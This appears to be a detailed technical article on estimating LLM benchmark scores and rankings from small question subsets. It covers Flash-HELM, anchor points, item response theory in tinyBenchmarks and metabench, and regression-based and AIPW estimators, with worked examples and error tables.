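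The stopping rule has a plus sign in the conference paper but a minus sign in the latest version. Anyone implementing the conference version would stop testing too soon. For example, a model that ranked 16th on 20 questions would get no more questions, even though its true rank could plausibly be 12th.

Perlitz and colleagues tested Flash-HELM on seven models that Stanford had added to HELM after the version they analysed, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of AI21 Labs' J2. Its ranks were close to the full HELM ranks, and every error was within the limit set for its tier. Flash-HELM reduced computation by a factor of 20 to 200.

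This is a better test than resampling old results, because the intervals were set without data from any of the seven models. But the test is small. Even if the 95% intervals were no wider than necessary, all seven models would fall inside them about 70% of the time.

### "Nearly the same ordering"

Hugging Face summarises the paper as showing that a 100- to 200-fold reduction in computation "preserved nearly the same ordering". This describes the broad ranking fairly but is misleading for the top of the leaderboard, where most readers look.

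At a 200-fold saving, the interval is four ranks either way, so a model that belongs in 10th place could appear anywhere from 6th to 14th. The largest observed deviation was smaller, at two ranks, but that could still put the third-best model first.

Kendall's tau can stay high despite such changes. Suppose 36 of the 37 models are split by rank into nine groups of four, and in each group the top two swap places with the bottom two. Each of these models moves by two ranks, and the leader falls to third. But only 36 of the 666 pairs of models change order, so tau is still 0.89.

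Flash-HELM makes its largest cuts only for weaker models. Under the stopping rule, any model that ranks 12th or higher after 50 questions per scenario is tested on at least 200, which limits the saving to about 20-fold. Testing one such model costs as much as testing ten weak models at a 200-fold saving. A developer who expects a new model to do well would therefore budget for a saving of 4-fold to 20-fold, or for none if the model may be the best.

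### How a weak model can change the leader

Some of the instability at the top comes from mean win rate itself. For a model m, with S scenarios and M models in total, it is

mean win rate = (1/S) × sum over scenarios of (models that m beats) / (M − 1)

HELM's scenarios use different scoring rules, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that counting wins removes the influence of their scales and of extreme scores. But it also makes a model's result depend on which other models are on the list.

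Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with two models on three datasets. Model A scores 10, 10 and 10, and model B scores 12, 12 and 8, so B leads by winning on two of the three. If a weaker model that scores 9 on every dataset is added, A beats it on all three, but B loses to it on the third. Adding another model that also scores 9 on every dataset puts A ahead.

| Models on the list | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
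|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33% | 67% |
| A, B and one weaker model | 67% | 67% |
| A, B and two weaker models | 78% | 67% |

The same thing happened on HELM, where the top two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a much weaker model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common because companies usually release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest one. The largest version beats them on nearly every scenario, while a rival from another company loses to them on a few.

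A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model or by training on a benchmark's test material. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows that when a model overtakes a rival on one dataset, its own win rate rises and the rival's falls, even though the rival's score has not changed. A developer could also withhold poor results, because HELM averages only the scenarios for which it has scores. If a model had win rates of 90%, 90% and 0%, its average would rise from 60% to 90% without the last result.

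This means that some changes in rank have nothing to do with the questions when an evaluator uses a subset. Averaging the scores avoids the problem, as long as the scoring scales are comparable. Stanford's later leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic both report a mean score (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

These leaderboards also sample questions within each task, with 100 per task for long documents and up to 1,000 per subset for Arabic. Models close in rank remain hard to separate. On the long-document leaderboard, the models in second to fifth place have mean scores between 51.9% and 53.0%, while chance variation on the three question-answering tasks alone gives each mean a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing models on the same questions would reduce the error in the differences between their scores.

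### One benchmark and the models of 2022 and 2023

Perlitz and colleagues studied only HELM, and they expect the exact numbers to change as models do. Four ranks can be a large difference in ability on a list of 37 widely varied models, but a small one on a list of a thousand similar models. If a leaderboard fills with models of similar ability, each model's rank will vary more even when its score is just as accurate. The intervals in Stanford's guide therefore do not apply to a comparison of today's leading models, and the guide works only with version 0.3.0 of HELM Classic.

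HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. An update from Stanford is therefore unlikely, but the code and existing results remain available, so other researchers can still repeat the analysis.

The finding about datasets also rests on the assumption that HELM's 16 scenarios are a sample from a larger set of equally good choices. Perlitz and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they accept that it would fail for a benchmark that deliberately covered every skill of interest. Redrawing that benchmark's scenarios would be a poor test of its reliability, because nobody would have chosen different ones.

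Even a subset that reproduced HELM's ranking perfectly would have the same gaps as HELM. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM's breadth and its publication of results for individual questions, but argues that it does not measure capabilities robustly. HELM's only test of sentiment analysis, for example, uses English film reviews. A model's rank on those reviews, whether there are 1,000 of them or 20, does not show how well it would judge the tone of a customer complaint.

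## Choosing representative questions and testing them on unseen models

Perlitz and colleagues drew their smaller versions of HELM at random, but stored results also make it possible to choose questions deliberately. If nearly the same models answered questions 12 and 40 correctly, a new model probably needs to answer only one of them. Several methods use this idea to choose a subset of questions from the source models' answers, along with a rule for estimating the full score from results on the subset. They then test the estimates on target models.

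The test's strictness depends on how researchers divide the models into source and target groups. A random division can put one variant of a model in the source group and another in the target group, which makes the target easy to predict. Dividing by release date is closer to real use, because the model that needs testing is normally newer than the source models.

### Anchor Points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, looked at the probability that each source model gave to the right answer of each question. They called two questions similar if these probabilities rose and fell together from model to model. An algorithm then picks a fixed number of questions so that every other question correlates as strongly as possible with one of them. Each chosen question, or anchor point, stands for the group of questions closest to it and counts in proportion to the group's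 size:

score = sum over anchor points of (group's share of all questions) × (probability given to the right answer)

A toy case with six questions and four source models shows the idea. For simplicity it uses right and wrong answers instead of probabilities.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong | I |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | I |
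| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | I |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | I |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | right | II |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right | II |

Question 1 can represent group I, with a weight of 4/6, and question 5 can represent group II, with a weight of 2/6. If a new model gets question 1 right and question 5 wrong, its estimated score is 4/6 × 1 + 2/6 × 0 = 67%, whereas a plain average of the two answers would give 50%. The estimate is exact if the new model follows the old pattern. If it breaks the pattern by getting question 6 right, its full score is 83%, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the two answers.

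Vivek and colleagues tested the method on 27 BERT-type models, which they trained on each task, and 60 pairings of a GPT-type model with a prompt. The six tasks came from GLUE, an older collection of language benchmarks. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose ten of these 87 as source models and used the method to rank the other 77. Averaged over subsets of 1 to 30 questions, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random questions, so anchor points got about 19% of pairwise comparisons wrong and random questions about 24%.

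Even very small sets could work well. On SST-2, a test of classifying lines from film reviews as positive or negative, scores on one set of three anchor points correctly showed which of two models was better 84% of the time. With three random questions, the figure was 67%.

The evidence for MMLU is much more limited. Vivek and colleagues used only six of its 57 subjects, with seven source models and seven targets. The average tau rose from 0.38 with random questions to 0.45 with anchor points, but for the subject "global facts" it fell from 0.25 to 0.15. They suspect that with so few source models, the correlations between questions about obscure facts were weak or accidental.

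The advantage also fades as subsets grow. In 19 of 30 comparisons, random questions did as well as anchor points before the subset reached 100 questions, and in five of those they went on to do better. One cause is that the score averages probabilities instead of counting right answers. Even on the full benchmark, ranking models by average probability does not give quite the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Vivek and colleagues present anchor points as a cheap way to check models during development, and say they do not want to replace large benchmarks.

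Source models would be unnecessary if similar questions could be recognised from their text. Vivek and colleagues tried grouping questions with a general-purpose program for comparing sentences, but on GLUE this did much worse than random selection, with an average tau of 0.33. In MMLU, high school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair of the six subjects, yet models often performed differently on them. *Scales++* (2025) had more success by describing each question by the cognitive demands it makes. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, it matched or beat methods based on source models and cut the up-front cost to about a tenth.

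### Item response theory

In tinyBenchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues adapted anchor points to answers scored only as right or wrong. Their simpler version lists whether each source model got a question right, then groups questions with similar lists. With 300 source models, each list has 300 entries. Some lists will match by coincidence, and patterns that held for older models may not hold for newer ones.

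Their preferred version uses item response theory, which Ndzomga's rule for agent tasks also drew on. It replaces the long list with a few numbers per question. The probability that a model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·t + b))

where t is the model's ability, a is how strongly the question depends on that ability, and b is the question's difficulty. For a model with t = 1 and a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the exponent is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, and P = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. A weaker model with t = 0 would have a probability of 0.38 on the same question, and a stronger one with t = 2 would have 0.92.

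The value of a determines how well a question separates models. If a were 0.2 instead of 1.5, the models with t = 0 and t = 1 would have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.43, and the question would hardly help tell them apart.

A model may be good at law and bad at arithmetic, so a single ability describes it crudely. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore give each model several abilities and each question one a value per ability, so that a·t becomes a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ and so on. They fitted versions with 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the one that best predicted answers they had held back. The software searches for the values of t, a and b that best reproduce the source models' answers. Nobody defines the abilities in advance, and they need not correspond to recognisable skills.

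Each question now has at most 16 numbers, up to 15 for a and one for b. To choose 100 anchor points, the method sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and takes the question nearest the centre of each. Each anchor point is again weighted by its group's share of the benchmark. For MMLU, the weights also make all 57 subjects count equally, so the method estimates the average subject score that Gu and colleagues prefer rather than the pooled score in the official script.

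### Filling in the answers to unseen questions

Once the target model has answered the anchor points, their weighted average already gives an estimate of its full score. Item response theory offers another. The evaluator keeps every question's a and b fixed and finds the value of t that best explains the target's answers. The formula then gives a probability of success on each question the target has not seen, and these probabilities fill the gaps:

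filled-in estimate = (right answers on the subset + sum of P over all other questions) / N

With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the observed answers make up 0.7% of this estimate and predictions make up the other 99.3%. Suppose the target gets 70 of the 100 right and the formula predicts an average of 65% on the rest. Leaving subject weights aside, the filled-in estimate is 0.007 × 70 + 0.993 × 65, or 65.0%. Ten more right answers would directly add only 0.07 points. They would affect the estimate mainly by raising t, which would raise the predictions for the remaining questions.

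This makes the estimate steady but dependent on the statistical model. If a new kind of training makes models good at questions that used to be hard, the old values of a and b will give misleading estimates, and a larger subset will not help much until it covers a good part of the benchmark. The anchor average relies on fewer assumptions but varies more from one choice of questions to another.

Maia Polo and colleagues combine the two:

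final estimate = w × (anchor average) + (1 − w) × (filled-in estimate)

w = e² / (e² + v/n)

Here n is the number of questions in the subset, v is the variance per question of the anchor average, and e is the typical error of the filled-in estimate. They find e by fitting the formula to some of the source models and checking its predictions on the others. They get v by dividing the variance per question of a random subset by four, which assumes that anchor points halve the standard error.

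Suppose the variance of a single answer is 0.2, so v is 0.05, and e is 3 points, or 0.03. With 100 questions, w = 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0005) = 0.64, so an anchor average of 70% and a filled-in estimate of 65% combine to about 68%. With 30 questions, w falls to 0.35, and the filled-in estimate gets more weight than the anchor average. The mix therefore relies less on the formula than the filled-in estimate does, and it gives more weight to the target's own answers as their number grows.

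The formula for w ignores uncertainty in the target model's estimated abilities. Maia Polo and colleagues measure e after fitting each model's abilities to half of all the questions. In use, the evaluator has only 100 answers per benchmark, from which the software may have to estimate as many as 15 abilities. Running several benchmarks at once reduces the problem, because testing the target model on all six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks provides 600 answers for fitting t.

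### The tests of tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues ran their main test on 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, using the models' answers to all six of its benchmarks. Three quarters of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. The researchers split the models at random in one version of the test and by date in another, with the newest quarter as targets.

With 100 questions per benchmark, the best methods had a mean absolute error of about 2 points under both divisions. For MMLU, the error on models released between 30 December 2023 and 18 January 2024 was 1.9 points. By the sampling formula, a random subset would need roughly 360 questions to reach an error of 2 points for a model with 65% accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues put the figure above 400 in their comparison.

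Three weeks is a short time for models to change. A harder test used the newest three quarters of the models as targets, which left only about 100 source models. The targets' releases spanned three months, and the errors did not change much. This is decent evidence that the method still works with ordinary progress among open models, but the test did not include a large jump in ability.

Among 99 targets from the random division, the MMLU error exceeded 4 points for only one model, which was extremely weak. If errors averaging 2 points followed a bell curve, about 11 of the 99 would have been larger than 4. The results are averages over five repetitions of the experiment, which may have smoothed out some large errors. An evaluator who uses one subset once should allow for occasional errors of more than 4 points.

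Another test used 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology or finance, which might do unusually well on some MMLU subjects and badly on others. Anchor points based on lists of right and wrong answers became clearly less accurate, while those based on item response theory were only slightly affected. The latter also had more even weights, so an odd answer to one question changed the estimate less.

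Maia Polo and colleagues report rank correlations only in charts, and conclude from them that tiny samples can rank models efficiently. Their choice of models made ranking easier, because they sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and picked them at even intervals. The selected models therefore ranged from weak to strong, with few groups of nearly equal ones.

The released versions contain 100 questions per benchmark, or 600 for the whole Open LLM Leaderboard. The smaller figure that people often quote, 180 questions instead of 29,000, comes from a finding that 30 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate the average of all six scores. Errors on separate benchmarks partly cancel in an average. If they were independent and equally large, the average would have an error about 2.4 times smaller than a single benchmark's. Thirty questions are therefore unlikely to give an MMLU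 score that is accurate to 2 points.

The released 100-question version of MMLU is the subset that performed best on the target models among several repetitions of the experiment. This is a sensible way to choose which subset to release, but it means the target models were no longer quite unseen. The subset's error on other models is therefore probably a little higher than in that test.

### metabench

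*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with results for more than 5,000 models on the same six benchmarks, and kept 10% of the models for the final test. It aims to choose questions that are good at separating models of similar ability, rather than anchor points that are typical of their group.

The selection has four steps:

1. Remove questions that more than 95% of the models answer correctly, that almost never separate models, or that have no correlation with the total score.
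2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark and keep the 350 questions that best predict the full score.
3. Fit an item response model with a single ability to those 350 questions.
4. Divide the range of abilities into bands, and for each band keep the question that gives the most information about models in it, provided that it clears a minimum.

For the simplest version of the item response model, the information in step 4 is

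information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The question with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has an information value of 0.44 for a model with t = 1. For a much stronger model with t = 3, P is 0.98 and the value drops to 0.04. A subset of such questions would measure average models well but strong ones badly, so Kipnis and colleagues pick questions for every band.

A fitted curve estimates the full score from the model's ability and its subset score. A plain average over questions chosen in this way would not estimate the full score, because they are not a fair sample of the benchmark. For the held-out models, the table shows root mean square errors, which give large misses more weight than mean absolute errors do. The estimates in the middle column of results are based only on the answers to that benchmark's own questions, and those in the last column are based on the answers to all 858 questions.

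| Benchmark | Questions kept | Error, own questions only | Error, all 858 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96 | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| ARC (science) | 145 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 237 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 154 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 133 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Average of all six | 858 | – | 0.58 |

The other benchmarks help because scores on all six are correlated. One common factor accounts for 79% of the variation in the six estimated abilities. A developer who only wants a HellaSwag score can run 93 questions, with an error of about 1.5 points. Reducing the error to 1 point requires also running the 765 questions from the other five benchmarks.

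Estimated and true average scores put the models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998. For the larger sets of 350 questions, the correlation was 0.987 on HellaSwag and about 0.965 on MMLU. These values cover hundreds of models of very different quality, so most pairs are easy to order.

Kipnis and colleagues argue that 395 models were too few for the 15 abilities in tinyBenchmarks, because the fitted values far outnumbered the models. That comparison is a little unfair, since each question had at most 16 values, which were fitted to answers from about 300 source models. But that is still a small sample for such a flexible formula, and Kipnis and colleagues' own check led them to prefer a single ability.

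Metabench reports halving the tinyBenchmarks error, with a mean absolute error of 0.97 points on MMLU. The improvement may come from its selection method, but metabench also had more than ten times as many source models and could draw on answers to other benchmarks. These causes can't be separated without testing both methods on the same models and data.

The metabench test was easier in one respect, because it divided the models at random rather than by date. The 6,875 models in the data came from 1,355 users, about five each, and many were modified copies of the same base model. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing several batches of clones. When they kept only each user's latest model, the scores had much the same distribution, but this does not show how well the method predicts the scores of a model unlike all the others. They leave testing on later models to future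 work.

A small public subset is also easy to memorise. Kipnis and colleagues trained three Llama models directly on metabench, and their scores on it rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points. Their scores on a second version with entirely different questions rose by only 0.4 to 3.3 points. Kipnis and colleagues released both versions, so a developer can use one during training and save the other for a final check.

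### Scores that are accurate on average but vary too much

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using their subsets for checkpoints during pretraining, but they tested them on models already submitted to a leaderboard. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tried the method on checkpoints. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. Any differences between the final scores were therefore due to chance, and such differences should be small on a useful benchmark.

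At the end of training, the ten models averaged 70.1% on the full HellaSwag. The anchor average gave 71.8% and the mixed estimate 68.8%, both within 2 points. But the estimates varied much more between models than the full-benchmark scores did. Averaged over training, the standard deviation between the ten models was 0.21 points on the full benchmark, 2.06 points with the anchor average and 2.42 points with the mixed estimate.

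Suppose a developer compares two training recipes by training one model with each, and one recipe is truly better by 1 point. If chance variation follows a bell curve, the model from the better recipe would score higher on the full HellaSwag more than 99.9% of the time. It would score higher on the 100-question estimates only 61% to 63% of the time, which makes them nearly useless for this comparison.

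The subsets also made progress during training look more erratic. Scores on the full benchmark rose almost without interruption over 21 checkpoints, with a Kendall's tau of 0.99 between score and training time. Tau fell to 0.84 with the anchor average and 0.80 with the mixed estimate, so 8% to 10% of checkpoint pairs were out of order. Madaan and colleagues partly fixed this by using the probabilities behind the answers instead of counting right and wrong ones, which raised tau to 0.93 and 0.94.

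They then used the estimates to rank 70 models. The table gives the percentage of pairs of models that the estimates ordered differently from the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Anchor average, all 70 | Mixed estimate, all 70 | Anchor average, best 14 | Mixed estimate, best 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.0 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| GSM8K | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| ARC | 12.2 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

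On HellaSwag, Kendall's tau over all 70 models was 0.88 for the anchor average and 0.79 for the mixed estimate. Among the best 14 models, the mixed estimate reversed 28 of the 91 pairs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the method may scale badly to stronger models. The HellaSwag and GSM8K results fit that conclusion, but the ARC results are evidence against it. Strong models also tend to have similar scores on HellaSwag, so any small subset would reverse more pairs.

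The mixed estimate came closer to the ten models' average on HellaSwag but ranked the 70 models less accurately. A method tuned to reduce score error can therefore make rankings worse, and a developer choosing between checkpoints may be better off with the plain anchor average.

Much of the problem Madaan and colleagues report is probably due to the small number of questions, although they present their results as a warning about item response theory, under the heading "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". The formula for paired comparisons gives a chance variation of about 1.7 to 3.2 points per model on any random 100 HellaSwag questions, for two models that differ on between 5.5% and 20% of the benchmark's questions. The measured 2.06 and 2.42 points fall inside that range. Madaan and colleagues compared their 100 questions only with the full benchmark. To show that item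 response theory itself was at fault, they would have needed to run the same ten models on random subsets of equal size.

A difference in prompts may also have made tinyBenchmarks less accurate in these tests. Madaan and colleagues ran HellaSwag and ARC without worked examples, while the leaderboard results used to build the subset came from prompts with examples. This could explain some of the errors in the average scores, such as an anchor average on ARC that was 6.5 points too high. It is less likely to explain the larger spread between models that all had the same prompt. None of these tests included the 100-question version of MMLU.

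Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones, a pattern that could result from a major change in architecture or training data. They also warn that a rapid rise in ability could put new models outside the range of the old data. They advise choosing new questions and refitting the formula from time to time with results from more modern models. That would keep the average error down, but it would not remove the variation that Madaan and colleagues measured, which comes from asking only 100 questions.

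### A 2-point error and the gaps at the top

An error of 2 points is larger than most differences readers look for in a table of leading models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 0.4 points apart on MMLU and 0.1 points apart on HellaSwag. Nine months later, o1 was only 5 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on MMLU.

If errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The table shows how often estimates with that much error would rank two models correctly. The last column assumes that the two models share half of the error variance because they answer the same questions.

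| True gap on the full benchmark | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 54% | 56% |
| 2 points | 71% | 79% |
| 5 points | 92% | 98% |

The estimates would order GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus correctly only slightly more often than chance. Metabench's smaller error of 1.43 points on MMLU would raise the probability to only about 58%, if the errors were independent.

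The same error matters much less for a developer who wants to know roughly how a new open model ranks. The base models in *Think Twice* have MMLU scores between 43% and 77%, and a 2-point error would rarely move one of them far from its correct rank.

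## Selected against random subsets, on similar and on stronger models

TinyBenchmarks and metabench had errors of 1 to 2 points, but their choice of questions is only one possible reason. Both also use source models' results to estimate a target's score from its answers, and that step could work on a random subset too. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare many methods on the same models with the same number of questions. They also need to include targets that are better than every source model, since those are the models people most want to test.

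### Eleven methods with 50 questions each

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from HELM Lite, the second Open LLM Leaderboard, GLUE and ImageNet, a test of image recognition. They included a 567-question version of MMLU but not HellaSwag. Each benchmark had results for 83 to 448 models.

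In the first test, a random three quarters of the models served as sources and the rest as targets, so the two groups were about equally strong. Each target answered 50 questions. The plain average on 50 random questions differed from the full score by 4.8 points.

Another method also drew its 50 questions at random, but fitted a ridge regression to the source models' results. This is a formula that predicts the full score from a weighted sum of the answers:

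predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software fits the weights to reproduce the source models' full scores, penalizing large weights to limit the influence of chance patterns. This regression reduced the error to 2.9 points. The tinyBenchmarks estimator, which mixes an anchor average with item response theory, had an error of 3.3 points and took far more computation. Fitting it on ImageNet took 29 minutes, compared with 0.02 seconds for the regression.

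On similar models, most of the reduction in error comes from the regression and very little from the choice of questions. When Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets and kept the one whose regression worked best on held-out source models, the error fell only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The weighted average over anchor points had an error of 4.9 points, slightly worse than the plain average over random questions.

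Regression helps partly because it can correct for an easy or hard subset. If the 50 questions are easy, the source models also score too high on them, and the fitted formula subtracts the difference. It also discounts good and bad luck. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance moves a 50-question score by about 7 points. A new model of the same kind that scores 54% on the subset has probably been lucky. The best prediction counts only part of its distance from the average:

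5² / (5² + 7²) = 0.34

The predicted score is 40 + 0.34 × 14, or about 45%. For models similar to the source models, this discount reduces the typical error from 7 points to about 4.

### Why regression fails on stronger models

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for both tests. AIPW is a corrected random average that they propose for when the targets are stronger than the sources.

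| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random questions and regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets and regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Anchor average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks estimator | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
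| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The methods that did best on similar models were among the worst on stronger ones. In the example above, the discount of 0.34 is right only for models drawn from the same group as the sources. A target with a true score of 70% would get an average prediction of 40 + 0.34 × 30, or about 50%, which is 20 points too low.

Giving each question its own weight creates another problem. If every source model fails a question, its relation to the full score can't be estimated from the data, and ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. A stronger target then gets no credit for answering it correctly. This may be one reason why adding questions hardly helped the regression. With 200 questions, the regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the random average's error had fallen to 2.0.

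The tinyBenchmarks estimator held up much better, probably because it depends less on the old range of scores. Its anchor average comes directly from the target's answers, and its item response curve allows an ability higher than any source model's. But it did no better than the plain random average, which requires no source models.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers matched the sources':

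similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because their agreement exceeds chance by 16 points out of a possible 32. Nearly every method except random sampling had larger errors on targets that were less similar to the sources. For regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This relationship is fairly weak, but it appeared even in the test on similar models.

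### Correcting a random average

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, an estimator from general statistics. It also uses regression, but fits it across questions instead of across models. For each target, the software takes the 50 questions the target has answered and fits a formula that predicts those answers from the source models' answers to the same questions. It then applies the formula to the whole benchmark. The estimate simplifies to

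estimate = target's average on the subset + (average prediction on the full benchmark − average prediction on the subset)

Suppose a target gets 60% of its 50 questions right, and the predictions for it average 60% on those questions but 55% on the full benchmark. The subset was apparently 5 points too easy, so the estimate is 60% minus 5 points, or 55%. If every prediction were 20 points too low, the difference between the two averages would still be 5 points. If the predictions were the same for every question, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the plain average, 60%.

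This approach is fitted to the target model's own answers, so it avoids the main weakness of the first regression, which is fitted across models and has to extrapolate to a level of ability outside its data. It also does not have to extrapolate to different kinds of questions, because the 50 questions are a random sample of the benchmark.

AIPW's gain depends on how well the predictions match the target's answers. If their correlation is r, the variance of the estimate falls by a share of up to

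r² / (1 + n/N)

With a small subset, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25% and the error by about 13%. On stronger models, AIPW's error was on average 12.6% lower than the random average's, and lower on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. On similar models the reduction was 30%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. With 200 questions, the gain on stronger models shrank to 2%, so AIPW is mainly useful for small subsets.

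### Using twice as many random questions

In Zhang and colleagues' averages, regression on 50 random questions has an error of 2.9 points and the best method 2.7, while a random average over 100 questions has an error of 3.3. This contradicts their conclusion that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions, even on similar models. The sampling formula also makes that conclusion unlikely, since doubling a random subset reduces its error by only 29%, and regression reduced it by 37%.

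The claim is closer to true for larger subsets. With 200 questions, random sampling has an error of 2.1 points, about the same as regression or tinyBenchmarks with 100 questions. Small benchmarks explain part of this, since 200 questions cover most of a test like RTE, which has only 277.

The claim is correct for stronger models. A random average over 100 questions has an error of 3.1 points, lower than the best result with 50 questions, which is AIPW's 4.0. The abstract NeurIPS lists for *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* omits the claim and says only that AIPW's gains "remain modest".

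### Newer models are not always stronger

TinyBenchmarks kept its error near 2 points on models released after its source models, which seems to conflict with these results. But developers of open models keep releasing small and weak ones, so the newest quarter of a leaderboard contains models at many levels, and most of them probably score within the range of the older ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the two groups don't overlap, and the models between the weakest half and the top 30% belong to neither.

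The two sets of results agree well. With 100 questions per benchmark, the number Maia Polo and colleagues used, Zhang and colleagues found that the same estimator had an average error of 2.1 points across their 19 benchmarks when the source and target models were similar. The error rose to 3.4 points when the target models were stronger. An error of about 2 points is therefore a reasonable expectation for an ordinary new open model, but too optimistic for one that beats every model in the source data.

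### Choosing questions that add new information

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that regression is the key step, but they find that a better choice of questions can improve it further. They select questions by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two questions X and Y it is

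I(X, Y) = sum of p(x, y) × log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of right and wrong, and each p is a share of the source models. If the same half of the models answers both questions correctly, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If the answers are unrelated, it is zero.

The selection rule is called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR):

1. Start with the question that has the most mutual information with the source models' full scores.
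2. For every remaining question, divide its mutual information with the full scores by its average mutual information with the questions already in the subset.
3. Add the question with the highest ratio, and repeat until the subset is large enough.

Suppose question A has a mutual information of 0.30 with the full scores and 0.20 with the chosen questions, for a ratio of 1.5. Question B has 0.20 and 0.05, for a ratio of 4. A is more informative by itself, but the rule picks B because A mostly repeats what the chosen questions already cover. In practice the rule favours questions of medium difficulty, whereas anchor points tend to reflect the benchmark's whole range of difficulty.

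The second change is to use kernel ridge regression, which can also give weight to pairs of questions. Getting two particular questions right may indicate more (or less) than the two separate answers would suggest. The prediction is a sum over the source models:

predicted score = sum of αⱼ × (cⱼ + 1)²

Here cⱼ is the number of subset questions that both the target and source model j answer correctly. The software fits one α for each source model. Expanding the square gives a term for every question and every pair of questions, so the software never has to list the pairs.

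Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks from the data Zhang and colleagues had prepared. They used 30 source models and 10% of each benchmark, or 54 questions on IFEval and about 1,200 on MMLU-Pro. They picked the source models from across the range of scores, so most targets fell within the range the sources covered. For the test on stronger models, they again used the weakest half as sources and the top 30% as targets.

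| Method | Error, similar models | Kendall's tau, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's tau, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR and kernel regression | 1.54 | 0.84 | 10.54 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets and kernel regression | 1.86 | 0.80 | 10.38 | 0.60 |
| tinyBenchmarks estimator | 1.85 | 0.80 | 3.67 | 0.73 |
| Anchor average | 3.77 | 0.74 | 9.04 | 0.69 |
| Random average | 2.80 | 0.77 | 3.12 | 0.76 |
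| AIPW | 2.38 | 0.77 | 2.89 | 0.77 |

On similar models, mRMR with kernel regression swapped about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the random average. On stronger models it swapped 24%, while the random average still swapped 12%. This may be partly because a question that no source model answers correctly can never add to any cⱼ in the formula, so a stronger target model's correct answer to it has no effect on the prediction for that model.

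Regression did badly even without a gap in ability between the source and target models. When the sources came from the weakest 70% of models and the targets from the remaining 30%, the mRMR method had an error of 7.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the random average.

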